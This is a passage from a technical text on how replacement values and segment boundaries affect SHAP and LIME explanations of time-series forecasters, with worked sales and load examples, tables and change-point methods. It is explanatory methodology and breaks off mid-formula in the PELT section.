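The overall mean is a common value in the series, but it may be impossible for a given month. If no December has ever fallen below 330, a December of 280 is unlike anything in the training data. The same-month mean avoids this, but the attributions then leave out the seasonal effect. A lag 12 value of 350, which equals that mean, gets an attribution of zero, although it supplies 210 of the forecast's 250 units. In a growing series, the mean of all past Decembers is also too low for a normal December now, so the average should cover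 only recent years or allow for the trend.

Replacing values with noise compares them with random ones of about the right level and spread. If the noise has a mean of 280 and a standard deviation of 100, lag 12 might get an attribution of 72 from a draw of 380 and 192 from a draw of 180. The attribution averages 132 over many draws, the same as for the overall mean, because this forecaster is linear. Over a longer stretch, independent draws produce a jagged series with no daily or yearly pattern, unlike anything in the training set of a model trained on smooth data.

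These differences do not always show up in tests. For classifiers, Papadeas and colleagues found mostly small differences in explanation quality between zero and average backgrounds.

### Samples from the training data

Another approach is to copy the replacement values from training windows, run the model once for each copy and average the forecasts. This again gives the same result as using the mean as the replacement if the forecaster is linear, but the result can differ for other forecasters because their average forecast need not equal the forecast for the average input.

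Suppose the sales forecaster adds 50 units whenever lag 12 is above 400, which raises the forecast to 390. Replacing lag 12 with its average, 280, removes all 50 units and gives an attribution of 182. If one training value in five is above 400, sampling replacements from the training data leaves an average of 10 of those units in the base value, so the attribution is 172. Sampling compares the forecast with the range of training months rather than with one artificial average month.

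Copying all the replacement values for a segment from a single training window is better than drawing each hour's value separately. The copied values then follow a realistic pattern, although they may not fit the values on either side. For example, a replacement from a mild week can put a low-demand Tuesday between two very cold days.

The attributions also depend on which windows the background set contains. *GroupSegment-SHAP* reports consistently high similarity between explanations after changing the background set ten times and nothing else. That test used one sample from each of four datasets, so it provides little evidence of how much the similarity varies between forecasts.

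### Marginal and conditional replacement

Marginal Shapley values use replacements drawn without regard to the inputs that remain, while conditional values take those inputs into account. If S is the set of inputs that keep their values x, and X stands for random values of the inputs, the two versions of the coalition's value are

marginal: v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_rest) ]

conditional: v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_rest) | X_S = x_S ].

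Jullum and colleagues point out that Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional version but estimated the marginal one, which is partly why both are in use.

The plain forecaster, 40 + 0.6 · lag 12, ignores lag 24 even when we add it to the table. We assume that the two lags are jointly normal with the same mean of 280, the same spread and a correlation of 0.9, and that lag 12 is 500 and lag 24 is 460. Knowing only lag 24, we would expect lag 12 to be 280 + 0.9 · 180 = 442, which raises the expected forecast by 0.6 · 162 = 97.2. Lag 12 then adds the remaining 34.8. In the other order, lag 12 adds the full 132 and lag 24 adds nothing. Averaging the two orders attributes 83.4 to lag 12 and 48.6 to lag 24.

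| Replacement | Lag 12 | Lag 24 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 132 | 0 | 132 |
| Conditional | 83.4 | 48.6 | 132 |

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) describes marginal values as true to the model and conditional values as true to the data. It argues that the right choice depends on the purpose, and gives one example for each choice.

Chen and colleagues argue for marginal values with the example of a bank that refuses a loan. The applicant wants to know what to change, and changing a feature that the model ignores cannot help. They trained a logistic regression to predict default, ranked each applicant's features once by each kind of value, and replaced up to ten of them with their means in that order. The predicted risk fell much faster with the marginal ranking. This result was almost guaranteed, because in a linear model the marginal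 value of a feature is exactly the change caused by setting it to its mean. The example still illustrates the argument well, since the applicant is dealing with this particular model.

Chen and colleagues illustrate the case for conditional values with a search for genes that affect the response to a cancer drug. They took real measurements of 1,000 genes, simulated a numeric response from 40 of them, and fitted a lasso, a linear model that tends to pick a few features from each correlated group. Conditional values identified more of the 40 genes than marginal values did, because they also assigned credit to genes that the lasso had left out. A researcher choosing genes for further experiments cares about the biology, not about which of several similar genes one model happened to use. Chen and colleagues add that credit from marginal values is also spread over correlated features if the model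 is an elastic net, which spreads its weights over them.

Jullum and colleagues object that marginal values rely on implausible inputs, and this objection is especially serious for time series. Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, reaches the opposite conclusion, calling the conditional approach causally unsound. In the sales example, a high value at lag 24 suggests that lag 12 was also high, but editing the lag 24 column changes neither lag 12 nor the forecast.

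Marginal values are better for a planner who asks what a forecaster used, but only if the replacements stay close to real windows. Conditional values suit someone who asks what in the sales history pointed to a high forecast.

Conditional values also require an estimate of how the inputs depend on one another, and that estimate can be wrong. Jullum and colleagues' package offers several ways to make this estimate.

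- The empirical method gives more weight to training rows that resemble the current one in the inputs that remain.
- The Gaussian method assumes a joint normal distribution, as in the example above. A copula version keeps each input's own distribution and uses the normal assumption only for the dependence between inputs.
- Conditional inference trees group similar training rows and sample from the matching group. They need a separate tree for nearly every coalition, which means 4,094 trees for twelve lags.
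- A neural network called a variational autoencoder learns to fill in any combination of missing inputs, so one network serves every coalition.
- Regression methods skip the sampling and predict the model's output directly from the inputs that remain.

The package compares these methods by the average squared difference between the model's output and each method's estimate of v(S). A lower score means a better estimate, but the lowest achievable score is unknown, so the comparison can rank the methods but can't show whether the best one is good enough.

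The replacement also affects tests of explanations. Zhao and colleagues ranked the values in the input windows of real forecasting models and deleted the highest-ranked ones first. When they replaced the deleted values with the training mean, their Shapley ranking did better in 26 of 27 runs than a ranking based on removing one value at a time. The advantage did not persist when they filled the deleted values conditionally.

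### Choosing a background by the model's output

An explanation of a number needs a reference value r, so that the question becomes "Why this forecast and not r?" Le Nguyen and Ifrim propose choosing the background so that the base value, which is the model's average output on the background, is close to r. The simplest way is to sample training series for which the model's output is near r. For a two-class classifier, they set r to 0.5, the output at which both classes are equally probable.

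They tested the rule on artificial series of 200 steps, each containing two bursts of sine waves. A hand-written classifier counted the cycles and returned "positive" if the two frequencies added up to more than 60. The correct attributions were therefore known, and the last column below gives their cosine similarity to TSHAP's attributions, where 1 means the same direction.

| Background | Average probability of the predicted class | Match with the correct attributions |
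|---|---|---|
| All zeros | 1.00 | −0.174 |
| Average series, classes weighted equally | 1.00 | 0.646 |
| Average training series | 0.99 | 0.708 |
| All training series | 0.62 | 0.906 |
| Series at the decision threshold | 0.54 | 0.911 |

The result depends partly on how Le Nguyen and Ifrim defined the correct attribution of each burst, which was its frequency minus 30 (half the threshold). A background with two bursts of frequency 30 was therefore bound to do well, while zeros did badly because they compare each burst with a frequency of 0. A second test, in which the model returned the sum of the frequencies as a number, shows that zeros are not always a bad choice. With r = 0, an all-zero background scored 0.922. With r = 80, backgrounds whose true values lay between 75 and 85 scored 0.941. This test is closer to forecasting, but its model measured a property of a complete series and did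 not predict future values.

In the sales example, a planner who asks why the forecast is 340 rather than the seasonal norm of 250 needs a background for which the model predicts about 250, such as the same-month mean.

But the rule fixes only the total to be explained, not how that total is divided among the inputs. Suppose a model forecasts the next month as the average of the last two. If those were 400 (lag 1) and 300 (lag 2), it predicts 350. A background of 280 for both lags gives an output of 280, and so does a background of 180 for lag 1 and 380 for lag 2. The attributions to lag 1 and lag 2 are 60 and 10 with the first background, but 110 and −40 with the second. The background series therefore also need to be realistic for the season and recent conditions.

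### Generating a realistic replacement

A *generator* is a model that learns what real series look like and produces a plausible replacement for the missing part. Meng trained one by hiding random time intervals in the training series and having a neural network reconstruct them. A second network learned to distinguish the reconstructions from real series, which pushed the first to produce more realistic output. Running the generator several times, with random connections switched off each time, gives several possible replacements.

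Meng's work concerns classifiers, and one of its checks is whether a classifier remains accurate after the replacement. High accuracy may mean that the altered series is realistic, but it may also mean that the generator has restored the information that the explanation was supposed to remove.

*GRAIL* (Menadjiev, Shen and colleagues, 2026) argues that a fixed replacement, such as a flat line or noise, often dominates the explanation and hides what the model's prediction really depends on. The method is also for classifiers and works on named regions of a series, such as the waves of a heartbeat.

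1. Describe each region by a few readable features, such as its level, trend and peak.
2. For a coalition, keep the observed values of the features that are present and draw the absent ones from reference data.
3. Generate the region with a Gaussian process, a probability model over curves, so that it fits those features and the signal at the region's edges.
4. Run the classifier on the result, average over several draws, and compute Owen values, a form of Shapley value for features nested in groups.

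Menadjiev and colleagues compared GRAIL with twelve other methods on six datasets. They measured faithfulness as the correlation between each part's attribution and the change in the classifier's output when they removed that part. In one version of the test, they removed parts with GRAIL's generator, and in the other they spliced in an unrealistic replacement. Four of the datasets show the pattern.

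| Data | Generator test: GRAIL | Generator test: best other method | Splice test: GRAIL | Splice test: best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic signals | 0.872 | −0.114 | −0.184 | 0.568 |
| Heartbeats (ECG) | 0.828 | 0.662 | 0.374 | 0.517 |
| Heartbeats with age and sex (LUDB) | 0.657 | 0.463 | 0.535 | 0.611 |
| Engine sensors (FordA) | 0.864 | 0.093 | 0.048 | 0.410 |

GRAIL clearly scores best when the test uses GRAIL's own generator. Menadjiev and colleagues recognise that a test favours methods that remove evidence in the same way, so they also report results under the splice test. There, at least one other method scores higher than GRAIL on each of the six datasets, which contradicts their statement that GRAIL still wins on real data. This reversal is good evidence for their claim that the replacement can decide the result, but weaker evidence that GRAIL's explanations are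 better.

Changing the reference data, for instance from healthy heartbeats to those of the predicted class, changes what the explanation means but hardly affected faithfulness, which stayed between 0.669 and 0.696 on the ECG data. Users therefore cannot rely on faithfulness scores to choose the reference data. The generator's uncertainty estimates were also inaccurate, so the range of its replacements does not reliably match the range of real values. It is also slow, taking 17.9 seconds per heartbeat. Only classifiers were tested, so the generator's value for forecasts remains unknown.

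### Why the replacement and the segment length interact

A replacement value that works for one hour may not work for a whole day. Suppose hourly load follows a smooth daily cycle between 80 and 120, with a mean of 100. Replacing the peak hour with 100 leaves a notch 20 units deep, while replacing a whole day with 100 produces 24 flat hours, which no ordinary day contains. The Euclidean distance between the original and altered windows is 20 in the first case and 69 in the second. The flat stretch also starts and ends with a jump of about 20 if the day is cut at its peaks, but with almost no jump if it is cut where the load crosses 100.

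With short segments, random masking instead creates more edges where the series can jump. A week of hourly load has 167 boundaries between hours but only 6 between days. If the method keeps or masks each segment with equal probability, about half of these boundaries separate a real value from a replacement, which gives around 84 possible jumps with hourly segments and 3 with daily ones. Longer segments therefore produce fewer jumps but longer unrealistic stretches. Replacing each hour with its usual value for that time of day helps with both problems, because a masked day keeps its normal shape.

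Some methods replace a segment with its own mean, so the segment's length affects what its attribution measures. A segment of one point is equal to its mean, so masking it changes nothing and its attribution is always zero. Suppose a linear model gives two neighbouring values, 500 and 300, weights of 0.6 and 0.1. If they form one segment, masking changes both to 400, and the attribution is 0.6 · 100 − 0.1 · 100 = 50. Replacing a segment with its mean removes its shape but keeps its level, so the attribution cannot show that a high level raised the forecast.

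The effect of conditional replacement depends on the segment's length because the surrounding values are less useful for predicting the middle of a long gap. Suppose each hour in a series depends only on the hour before, with a correlation of 0.9, and the readings on both sides of a gap are 20 above average. The expected value for a single missing hour is 19.9 above average, so the replacement almost restores what was removed. In the middle of a 23-hour gap, the expected value is only 10.5 above average, and in the middle of a week-long gap it is practically average. When the surrounding values remain, masking a short segment conditionally may therefore barely change the forecast, even if the model relies on that segment. Masking a long segment has nearly the same effect as replacing it with the overall mean.

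Using a generator does not remove the dependence on segments either. When Menadjiev and colleagues replaced expert-marked heartbeat regions with automatically detected ones, the real signal became much less probable under their generator: the log-density per sample fell from −12.4 to −67.0. They attribute the drop to boundaries placed where the generator's assumptions about the edges were badly wrong.

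## Cutting the input window into equal segments

The simplest way to group time points is to cut the input window into segments of equal length. The user has to choose a segment width and a starting point, though software often sets the starting point by default. Both choices can change the explanation even though the model stays the same.

### Uniform and exponential segments in LIME

The basic option in TS-MULE, Schlegel and colleagues' LIME method for forecasting models, is uniform segmentation, which cuts a window of n points into about n/m segments of m points each. If m does not divide n, the final segment has a few points more or fewer than the rest. A 24-hour input window cut into 4-hour segments has six segments, so LIME's linear function has six coefficients, one per segment.

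TS-MULE also has an exponential variant, which doesn't require a chosen segment width. Starting from the oldest point, the segment lengths follow the powers of e (1, 2.7, 7.4, 20.1 and so on) as whole numbers, and the newest segment covers the remaining points. Rounding down gives lengths of 1, 2, 7 and 14 for a 24-step window, and 1, 2, 7, 20 and 42 for a 72-step window. Schlegel and colleagues used both window lengths in their experiments.

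They consider the long final segment a benefit because it puts more weight on the latest points. But a segment can get a large attribution simply because it is long. If every hour of a 24-hour window raised the forecast by 1 unit, the four segments would get attributions of 1, 2, 7 and 14, although the model relied on every hour equally. The latest 14 hours also share a single attribution, so the explanation is coarsest for the hours where a short-term forecaster often needs the most detail.

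Studies of load forecasting have used segments of unequal length, with short ones near the forecast and long ones further back. *Explainable Load Forecasting with Covariate-Informed Time Series Foundation Models* divides the past load into the last 24 hours, the rest of the last week, the three weeks before that, and everything older. *A Hierarchy of Entropy-Shapley Games for Multivariate Predictive Uncertainty* (2026) explains forecasts of one day's load with three segments: the last 24 hours, the three days before, and the rest of the week. Three calendar features bring the total to six players, which form 64 coalitions. With 25 background samples per coalition, explaining one forecast takes about 1,600 model runs.

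### Stationary windows and daily segments in SHAP

In *WindowSHAP*, Nayebi, Tipirneni and colleagues used equal segments with SHAP to explain classifiers of hospital data. Their stationary version cuts each variable's series into windows of length l and treats each window as a player. The windows are cut from the start of the series, so any shorter window comes last and covers the newest data. One of their models reads 48 hours of intensive-care records and predicts whether the patient will die in the following 48 hours. They explained it with l = 5, which gives nine five-hour windows and a final three-hour window.

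Papadeas and colleagues, who also studied classifiers, avoid such a short remainder by fixing the number of segments instead of the width. The lengths then differ by at most one point. For example, a 168-hour window cut into ten segments would have eight of 17 hours and two of 16.

The Shapley formula stays the same, with segments in place of points. Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas (2021) show in *groupShapley* that values computed for groups keep all the usual properties, including the sum rule. For M features in G groups, the number of terms in the formula falls from 2^(M−1) to 2^(G−1). With 50 features in five groups, it falls by a factor of more than 10¹³.

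Grouping points reduces computation only if the points are grouped before the values are calculated. Calculating a value for every point and then adding up the values in each group takes as much computation as using no groups. *ShaTS* (2025), a method for explaining anomaly detectors in industrial systems, compares the two procedures with one group for each of 44 sensors and actuators. As the input window grew, the time per explanation stayed nearly constant with groups fixed beforehand, but soon exceeded the one-second limit for real-time use when point values were added up afterwards.

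For hourly data, a day is a natural segment. In their load forecaster, Hertel and colleagues treat seven daily segments and six outside variables as 13 players, instead of treating 2,184 inputs separately. With 100 background samples and ten random orders, each run forwards and backwards, this grouping reduces the model runs for one explanation from 4,368,000 to 26,000. Their SHAPformer needs no background samples, so it can evaluate all 8,192 coalitions of the 13 players. For economic series, García-García and colleagues suggest windows of consecutive days or weeks.

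### Sliding a window along the series

Nayebi and colleagues worried that stationary windows may explain points near a boundary poorly, so their sliding version moves one window along the series in small steps, called strides. At each position, it compares the window with everything outside it. Le Nguyen and Ifrim's method, TSHAP, uses the same idea for classifiers and for models that assign a number to a whole series.

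With a single variable, there are only two players at each position, the window w and the rest of the series. The window's Shapley value is

φ(w) = ½ [ f(x) − f(x with w masked) ] + ½ [ f(x with only w kept) − f ].

The first bracket is the amount the window adds when it joins after the rest, and the second is the amount it adds when it joins before. These are the only two orders, so four evaluations of the model give the exact value. In the shop example with the extra rule, take March as the window. The forecast is 117 with all three months, 99 without March, 112 with March alone and 100 with none. March gets ½ · 18 + ½ · 12 = 15, the same as in the three-player calculation.

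To get a value for each time point, TSHAP divides every window's value by the window's length and averages the results over all windows that contain the point. If there are several background series, it averages over those too. When the stride is longer than one step, it interpolates the values of the skipped windows. Le Nguyen and Ifrim set the window length to 10% of the series and the stride to 5 steps.

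### How the cost grows

The table gives the number of model runs needed for exact values on a week of hourly data, with one variable and one background series.

| Units | Number of units | Model runs |
|---|---|---|
| Single hours | 168 | about 4 × 10⁵⁰ |
| 6-hour segments | 28 | 268,435,456 |
| 12-hour segments | 14 | 16,384 |
| Daily segments | 7 | 128 |
| 24-hour window, moved 1 hour at a time | 145 | 292 |
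| 24-hour window, moved 6 hours at a time | 25 | 52 |

Each additional segment doubles the number of runs, but each additional position of a sliding window adds only two because f(x) and f are the same at every position and need computing only once, as Skandali (2026) notes in *From Local to Global Explainability in Time Series Classification*.

Sampling keeps the amount of computation manageable when segments are narrow. For each random order, SHAP runs the model one more time than there are segments, so computation grows in proportion to the number of segments if the number of orders stays the same. In LIME, the user chooses the number of altered windows, perhaps 1,000 regardless of segment width. The amount of computation then hardly changes, but narrower segments leave more coefficients to estimate from the same 1,000 forecasts, so random sampling affects each coefficient more.

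Both kinds of window need more computation when the series has several variables. With stationary windows, the number of players is multiplied by the number of variables. Sliding WindowSHAP has two players per variable at each position, one inside the window and one outside, so eight variables give 65,536 coalitions per position. The computation needed at each position does not depend on the window's length.

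Nayebi and colleagues measured how much segmenting reduces computing time on a classifier with 62 variables and 120 hourly steps, or 7,440 separate inputs. Without segments, KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values from a sample of coalitions, took about 104 seconds and 90 GB of memory. Merging each ten consecutive hours into one segment reduced the number of players to 744 and the computing time by 80%. This reduction in time is much smaller than the formula for exact Shapley values would suggest, because KernelSHAP evaluates only a sample of the coalitions.

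### Spreading a segment's value over its points

Plots and many tests of explanations need a value for every time point, but a segment has only one. Papadeas and colleagues point out that copying this value to each point in the segment is wrong because it multiplies the total by the segment's length. They divide the value by the length instead, as do Nayebi and colleagues. A segment with value φ and k points then contributes k · φ/k = φ, so the point values still add up to the model's output minus the base value.

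Dividing a segment's attribution by its length makes the total correct but doesn't show where in the segment the effect came from. Suppose a linear forecaster reads six values, and only the third differs from its replacement. The true contributions are (0, 0, 6, 0, 0, 0).

| Segments | Segment values | Values after spreading |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 and 4–6 | 6, 0 | 2, 2, 2, 0, 0, 0 |
| 1–2, 3–4 and 5–6 | 0, 6, 0 | 0, 0, 3, 3, 0, 0 |
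| 1, 2–4 and 5–6 | 0, 6, 0 | 0, 2, 2, 2, 0, 0 |

Each row adds up to 6, and its segment values are correct. In the first row, for example, something in points 1 to 3 did raise the forecast by 6. But dividing each segment's value among its points makes point 1 appear to matter in the first row and point 4 in the others, although neither affects the model's forecast. The first and last rows use the same segment width and differ only in where the boundaries start. Copying each segment's value to all its points without dividing it would have made the first row (6, 6, 6, 0, 0, 0), which adds up to 18.

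Spreading each segment's attribution evenly over its hours can also change which segment looks most important if the lengths differ. If a full day gets 12 units and a three-hour remainder gets 6, the day has the larger total, but the remainder has 2 units per hour and the day only 0.5. A planner who asks which part of the history mattered most needs the totals, while the hourly values show where the effect is most concentrated. It is therefore safest to report each segment's total with its length, and to use the spread values only for plots and tests.

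Positive and negative contributions within a segment can cancel out. If a linear forecaster responds to the difference between the third and fourth values, their contributions might be 5 and −5. Segments of width 2 put both values in the same segment, so every attribution is zero. Segments of width 3 separate them, so the two segments get attributions of 5 and −5.

Nayebi and colleagues see such cancellation as an advantage because it shows a window's "true insignificance". In this example, the window's net effect on the forecast is zero, but with a width of 2, the explanation doesn't show that the model uses both values.

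Sliding windows make the result depend less on where the boundaries start, but the values assigned to the points may no longer add up to the total contribution. For example, if six points contribute (0, 0, 6, 0, 0, 0) and a window of three points moves one step at a time, the four windows get 6, 6, 6 and 0. Dividing each window's value by 3 and averaging over the windows that contain each point gives (2, 2, 2, 1.33, 1, 0), which adds up to 8.33, not 6. If the 6 is in the last position, the total is 3.67.

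The totals are wrong because points near the ends belong to fewer windows. The newest value belongs to only one window, and many short-term forecasters rely on that value most. Le Nguyen and Ifrim also acknowledge that TSHAP's sliding window can spread credit from relevant time steps to irrelevant ones nearby.

Averaging over complete sets of segments avoids the wrong total. With a width of 3, the boundaries can start in three places, and averaging the spread values from all three placements gives (0.67, 1.33, 2, 1.33, 0.67, 0), which adds up to 6 and peaks in the right place. This works for any model explained with SHAP, because each placement covers every point exactly once and satisfies the sum rule. The drawback is that it takes many more model runs. For a week of hourly data, daily segments can start at 24 different hours, and 23 of these placements have eight segments instead of seven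 because the two end segments are incomplete. Exact values for all 24 placements take 128 + 23 · 256 = 6,016 model runs, about 47 times as many as for a single set of seven segments.

### When boundaries change the segment values themselves

In the linear examples, a segment's value is the sum of the values its points would get separately. This also holds when points interact in pairs, but it can fail when three or more points interact together.

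To see why, fix the replacement for every point, so that v(S) is the model's output when the points in S keep their values. We can write any such function as a base value plus a sum of effects,

v(S) = v(∅) + Σ a(T),

where the sum runs over all non-empty sets T contained in S. For a single point, a(T) is what the point adds by itself. For a pair, it is what the two add together beyond their separate effects, and so on for larger sets.

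SHAP divides each effect a(T) equally among the points in T because, when points arrive in random order, the effect appears when the last member of T arrives, and every member is equally likely to be last. When the players are segments, the effect appears once every segment that contains a member of T has arrived, so these segments share it equally, no matter how many members each contains.

Now compare a segment's value with the sum of its points' values.

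- A single-point effect goes entirely to that point, and entirely to its segment.
- If both points of a pair are in one segment, each gets half of the pairwise effect, and the segment gets all of it.
- If a pair lies across two segments, each point gets half, and so does each segment.

The two calculations agree in every case. So if a model has only single-point and pairwise effects, a segment's Shapley value equals the sum of its points' Shapley values, wherever the boundaries are. This is no longer true for a three-point effect if two of the points are in one segment and the third is in another. Adding up the point values gives the first segment ⅔ of the effect and the second ⅓, but calculating Shapley values for the segments directly gives each ½.

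A simple example is a model that multiplies three inputs. Each input is 1 when present and 0 when masked, so the output is 1 if all three are present and 0 otherwise.

| Players | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three separate points | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Input 1; inputs 2 and 3 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Inputs 1 and 2; input 3 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |

Suppose a model adds a bonus of 12 units to its forecast whenever sales have been above average for three months running. The three months would get values of (4, 4, 4) if each were its own segment, and (6, 3, 3) or (3, 3, 6) if two neighbouring months shared a segment and its value were spread equally over them. Moving one boundary changes the most important month from the first to the last, although the model treats all three alike.

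Input 1's attribution also rises from 1/3 to 1/2 when only the other two inputs are merged. *Beyond Single-Feature Importance with ICECREAM* (2023) describes this as a general property of Shapley-based methods. The attributions must add up to the same total, so if a group's attribution differs from the sum of its members' attributions, those of other players must change.

Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas proved that, for conditional Shapley values, a group's value equals the sum of its members' values if the model is a sum of separate functions, one per group, and the groups are statistically independent. Neighbouring segments are rarely independent. With conditional replacement, even a linear forecaster can produce effects that involve three or more points, because the expected value of a missing point depends on which others are present. The pairwise rule is therefore safe only with fixed replacements,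 or with an average over several fixed background series.

*Towards Attributions of Input Variables in a Coalition* (2023) also traces the mismatch to interactions that include some but not all members of a group. Under its definition of a group's attribution, unlike SHAP's, a pairwise interaction between a variable inside the group and one outside it counts as a conflict.

LIME handles the product differently. If every on/off pattern has the same weight, a unit's coefficient is the average output with the unit on minus the average output with it off. With three separate points, one of the four patterns that include input 1 gives an output of 1, so each coefficient is 1/4 and the three add up to only 3/4. With two segments, one of the two patterns that include a given segment gives an output of 1, so each coefficient is 1/2 and they add up to 1. LIME's coefficients do not have to satisfy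 the sum rule, so changing the number of segments can change their total as well as how it is divided.

Comparing each segment separately with the rest of the series has the opposite problem. In the product example, each of the three points gets ½ · (1 − 0) + ½ · (0 − 0) = 1/2, for a total of 3/2. Skandali explains that such values need not add up because each segment has a different opposing player, so each value comes from a different game.

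The same arithmetic applies to any effect of size 1 that requires all of its points to be present. The table shows how much each non-overlapping segment gets, with the total in brackets.

| Segments the effect spans | SHAP | LIME with equal weights | Each segment against the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 (1) | 1 (1) | 1 (1) |
| 2 | 1/2 (1) | 1/2 (1) | 1/2 (1) |
| 3 | 1/3 (1) | 1/4 (3/4) | 1/2 (3/2) |
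| 4 | 1/4 (1) | 1/8 (1/2) | 1/2 (2) |

All three methods agree if no effect spans more than two segments. When an effect spans more than two, LIME understates the total effect and the segment-against-rest method overstates it. Suppose a load forecaster raises its forecast only after four cold days in a row. With daily segments, LIME reports a total effect of half the increase, and the segment-against-rest method reports twice the increase. With two-day segments that each contain two of the cold days, every method reports the full increase. Narrower segments show more detail but make the result depend more on the choice of method.

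Some model structures rule out this problem. In a boosted ensemble whose trees make at most two splits on the way to any leaf, no effect involves more than two columns. If each column is one lag and the replacement values are fixed, moving a boundary changes a segment's total only by changing which points are added up. This is not guaranteed for deeper trees or neural networks.

To compute Owen values, Hertel and colleagues first treat the whole past load as a single player alongside temperature, the calendar and the other outside variables. They then divide the load's share among the seven days. Cutting the load into 14 half-days would change only this division, whereas with ordinary Shapley values it could also change the attribution of temperature. This is a good reason to prefer Owen values when comparing several segment widths for one series in a model with outside variables.

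### Choosing the width

A sensible starting width for the segments is the length of the season or event that the explanation should show. Dividing that length by the sampling interval gives the width in time steps.

| Data | Natural unit | Width |
|---|---|---|
| Load every 15 minutes | Day | 96 |
| Hourly load | Day | 24 |
| Daily sales | Week | 7 |
| Monthly passengers | Quarter or year | 3 or 12 |

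The segment width should be a whole multiple of the seasonal period or divide it exactly. Daily segments of hourly load each contain one morning and one evening, so a difference between two of them reflects the day rather than the time of day. Six-hour segments separate morning from evening and repeat at the same hours every day. If 10-hour segments start at midnight, the next ones start at 10:00, 20:00, 06:00 and 16:00, so they cover different hours from one day to the next and are hard to compare.

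The amount of computation limits how narrow the segments can be. Dividing a week of load into days gives seven segments and 128 coalitions, while dividing it into six-hour segments gives 28 segments and more than 268 million coalitions. Many forecasters need detail near the forecast. If it matters only there, the last day can be divided into four six-hour segments and the six earlier days left whole, which gives ten segments and 1,024 coalitions. The segments are then no longer all equal, but their boundaries are still fixed in advance.

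Events do not always match the seasonal period. A 30-hour cold spell will span two or three daily segments wherever the boundaries are. Schlegel and colleagues raise the objection that a fixed width can split a meaningful pattern or combine it with unrelated points. If the main interest is events of a known length, such as two-week promotions, their duration is a better guide to segment width than the seasonal period.

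Skandali finds no clear rule for choosing a window length, and notes that changing the length or the stride can substantially change the importance map for the same classifier and series. Seasonality narrows the options but doesn't determine a single length. Dynamic WindowSHAP uses the attributions to set the windows, splitting any window whose attribution is above a threshold.

### Counting back from the forecast or following the calendar

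After choosing a segment width, an analyst must still decide where to place the boundaries. They can count back from the forecast, so that a segment always covers the same lags, or tie the boundaries to the calendar, so that it always covers the same dates or clock hours.

Suppose each segment is 4 time steps wide and we count back from the forecast. The newest segment covers lags 1 to 4, and the next one covers lags 5 to 8. A spike at lag 4 is in the newest segment, but one time step later it is at lag 5, in the next one.

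Suppose the spike adds 8 units to both forecasts and nothing else affects them. Spreading the segment's credit evenly then gives 2 units to each of its four time points in both explanations. For the earlier forecast, those points are the spike and the three after it, but for the later forecast, they are the spike and the three before it. A planner who compares the two plots might conclude that the model has started to rely on a different part of the history, although only the segment boundaries have moved.

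Tying the segments to the calendar keeps the spike in the same block of dates while it remains in the input window, but the blocks at the two ends are usually incomplete. Hertel and colleagues show a forecast that starts at 13:00 on 1 December 2019. Their seven segments cover the preceding 168 hours, so each 24-hour segment runs from 13:00 to 13:00. Splitting the same window by calendar day would give 11 hours on 24 November, six full days, and 13 hours on 1 December. That makes eight segments instead of seven and doubles the number of coalitions.

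Another of their forecasts starts at 22:00. If its input window were cut into calendar days, the oldest segment would have only two hours and would be better merged with the following day. An incomplete newest segment should usually stay separate because recent values often matter most, but its attribution will tend to grow during the day simply because it contains more hours.

Counting segments back from the forecast suits questions about how much of the past a model uses. It also allows averages over many forecasts, since "the last 24 hours" means the same thing each time. If the window length is not a multiple of the segment width, the shorter segment should be at the oldest end. A 100-hour window cut into 24-hour segments then has four full days next to the forecast and four hours left over at the oldest end. Stationary WindowSHAP counts from the start of the series instead, so the newest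 four hours would become a short segment of their own.

Calendar boundaries are better for explaining the effect of a particular event, such as a strike on Tuesday, and for following that effect from one forecast to the next. If evening activity continues past midnight, cutting at 04:00 instead of at midnight keeps each evening's activity in one segment, and each segment still covers 24 hours.

If forecasts always start at a calendar boundary, counting segments back from the forecast start gives the same segments as aligning them to the calendar. For example, a system that forecasts at midnight and counts back in 24-hour steps gets calendar days. Counting back also reproduces an earlier forecast's boundaries whenever the start has moved forward by a whole number of segment widths. A team that forecasts every hour can therefore keep daily segments comparable by matching each explanation with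 the one from the same hour on the previous day.

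## Placing segment boundaries by the data or by the model's response

The boundaries of equal segments don't depend on what happens inside the input window. Adaptive methods set new boundaries for each window, so a 30-hour cold spell can have its own segment instead of being split across two or three day-long ones. Researchers call many of these methods "dynamic", whether they are data-driven or model-guided. Changing the forecaster but keeping the same series may move model-guided boundaries but not data-driven ones.

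Segment boundaries based on the data are easy to confuse with boundaries based on the model's response. For example, García-García and colleagues recommend Dynamic WindowSHAP for detecting structural changes in economic series. But the method sizes its windows by their importance to the model, so it can find a structural change only if the model responds to it.

A short series is enough to show the difference. Suppose a shop's sales over twelve days are

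10, 12, 10, 12, 20, 22, 20, 22, 20, 22, 20, 22.

Sales jump after day 4 and then alternate around a steady level.

### Change points with a penalty

Change-point detection searches for positions where the statistical properties of a series change. Skandali builds segments for explaining classifiers with one such method, PELT (Pruned Exact Linear Time). It chooses the number of change points m and their positions to minimise

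Σ C(segment) + β · m.

The cost C measures how badly a segment fits a simple description, and β is the penalty for each change point. A common cost is the sum of squared distances between a segment's values and their mean, which gives these totals for the shop.

| Change points | Cost of the segments | Total with β = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 278.7 | 278.7 |
| After day 4 | 12 | 14.5 |
| After every day | 0 | 27.5 |

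A single change point after day 4 has the lowest total for any penalty between about 1.3 and 267. The method starts to cut off single days below that range and leaves the window whole above it. The value 2.5 comes from the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which sets β = p · log n, where n is the length of the series and p is the number of parameters that each change point adds. With p = 1 and n = 12, this is 2.48. The Akaike criterion uses 2p regardless of length, so it allows more change points in long series.

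With squared distances, a fixed penalty works only if the series is suitably scaled. If the shop recorded the same sales as 100, 120, 100 and so on, every squared distance would be a hundred times larger while the penalty stayed at 2.5, so each day would become its own segment. Dividing the series by an estimate of its noise beforehand prevents this.

PELT finds the exact minimum without trying every combination. If F(s) is the lowest total for the first s values, then

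F(s) = min over t < s of [ F(t) + C(values t+1 to s) + β ], with F(0) = −β,

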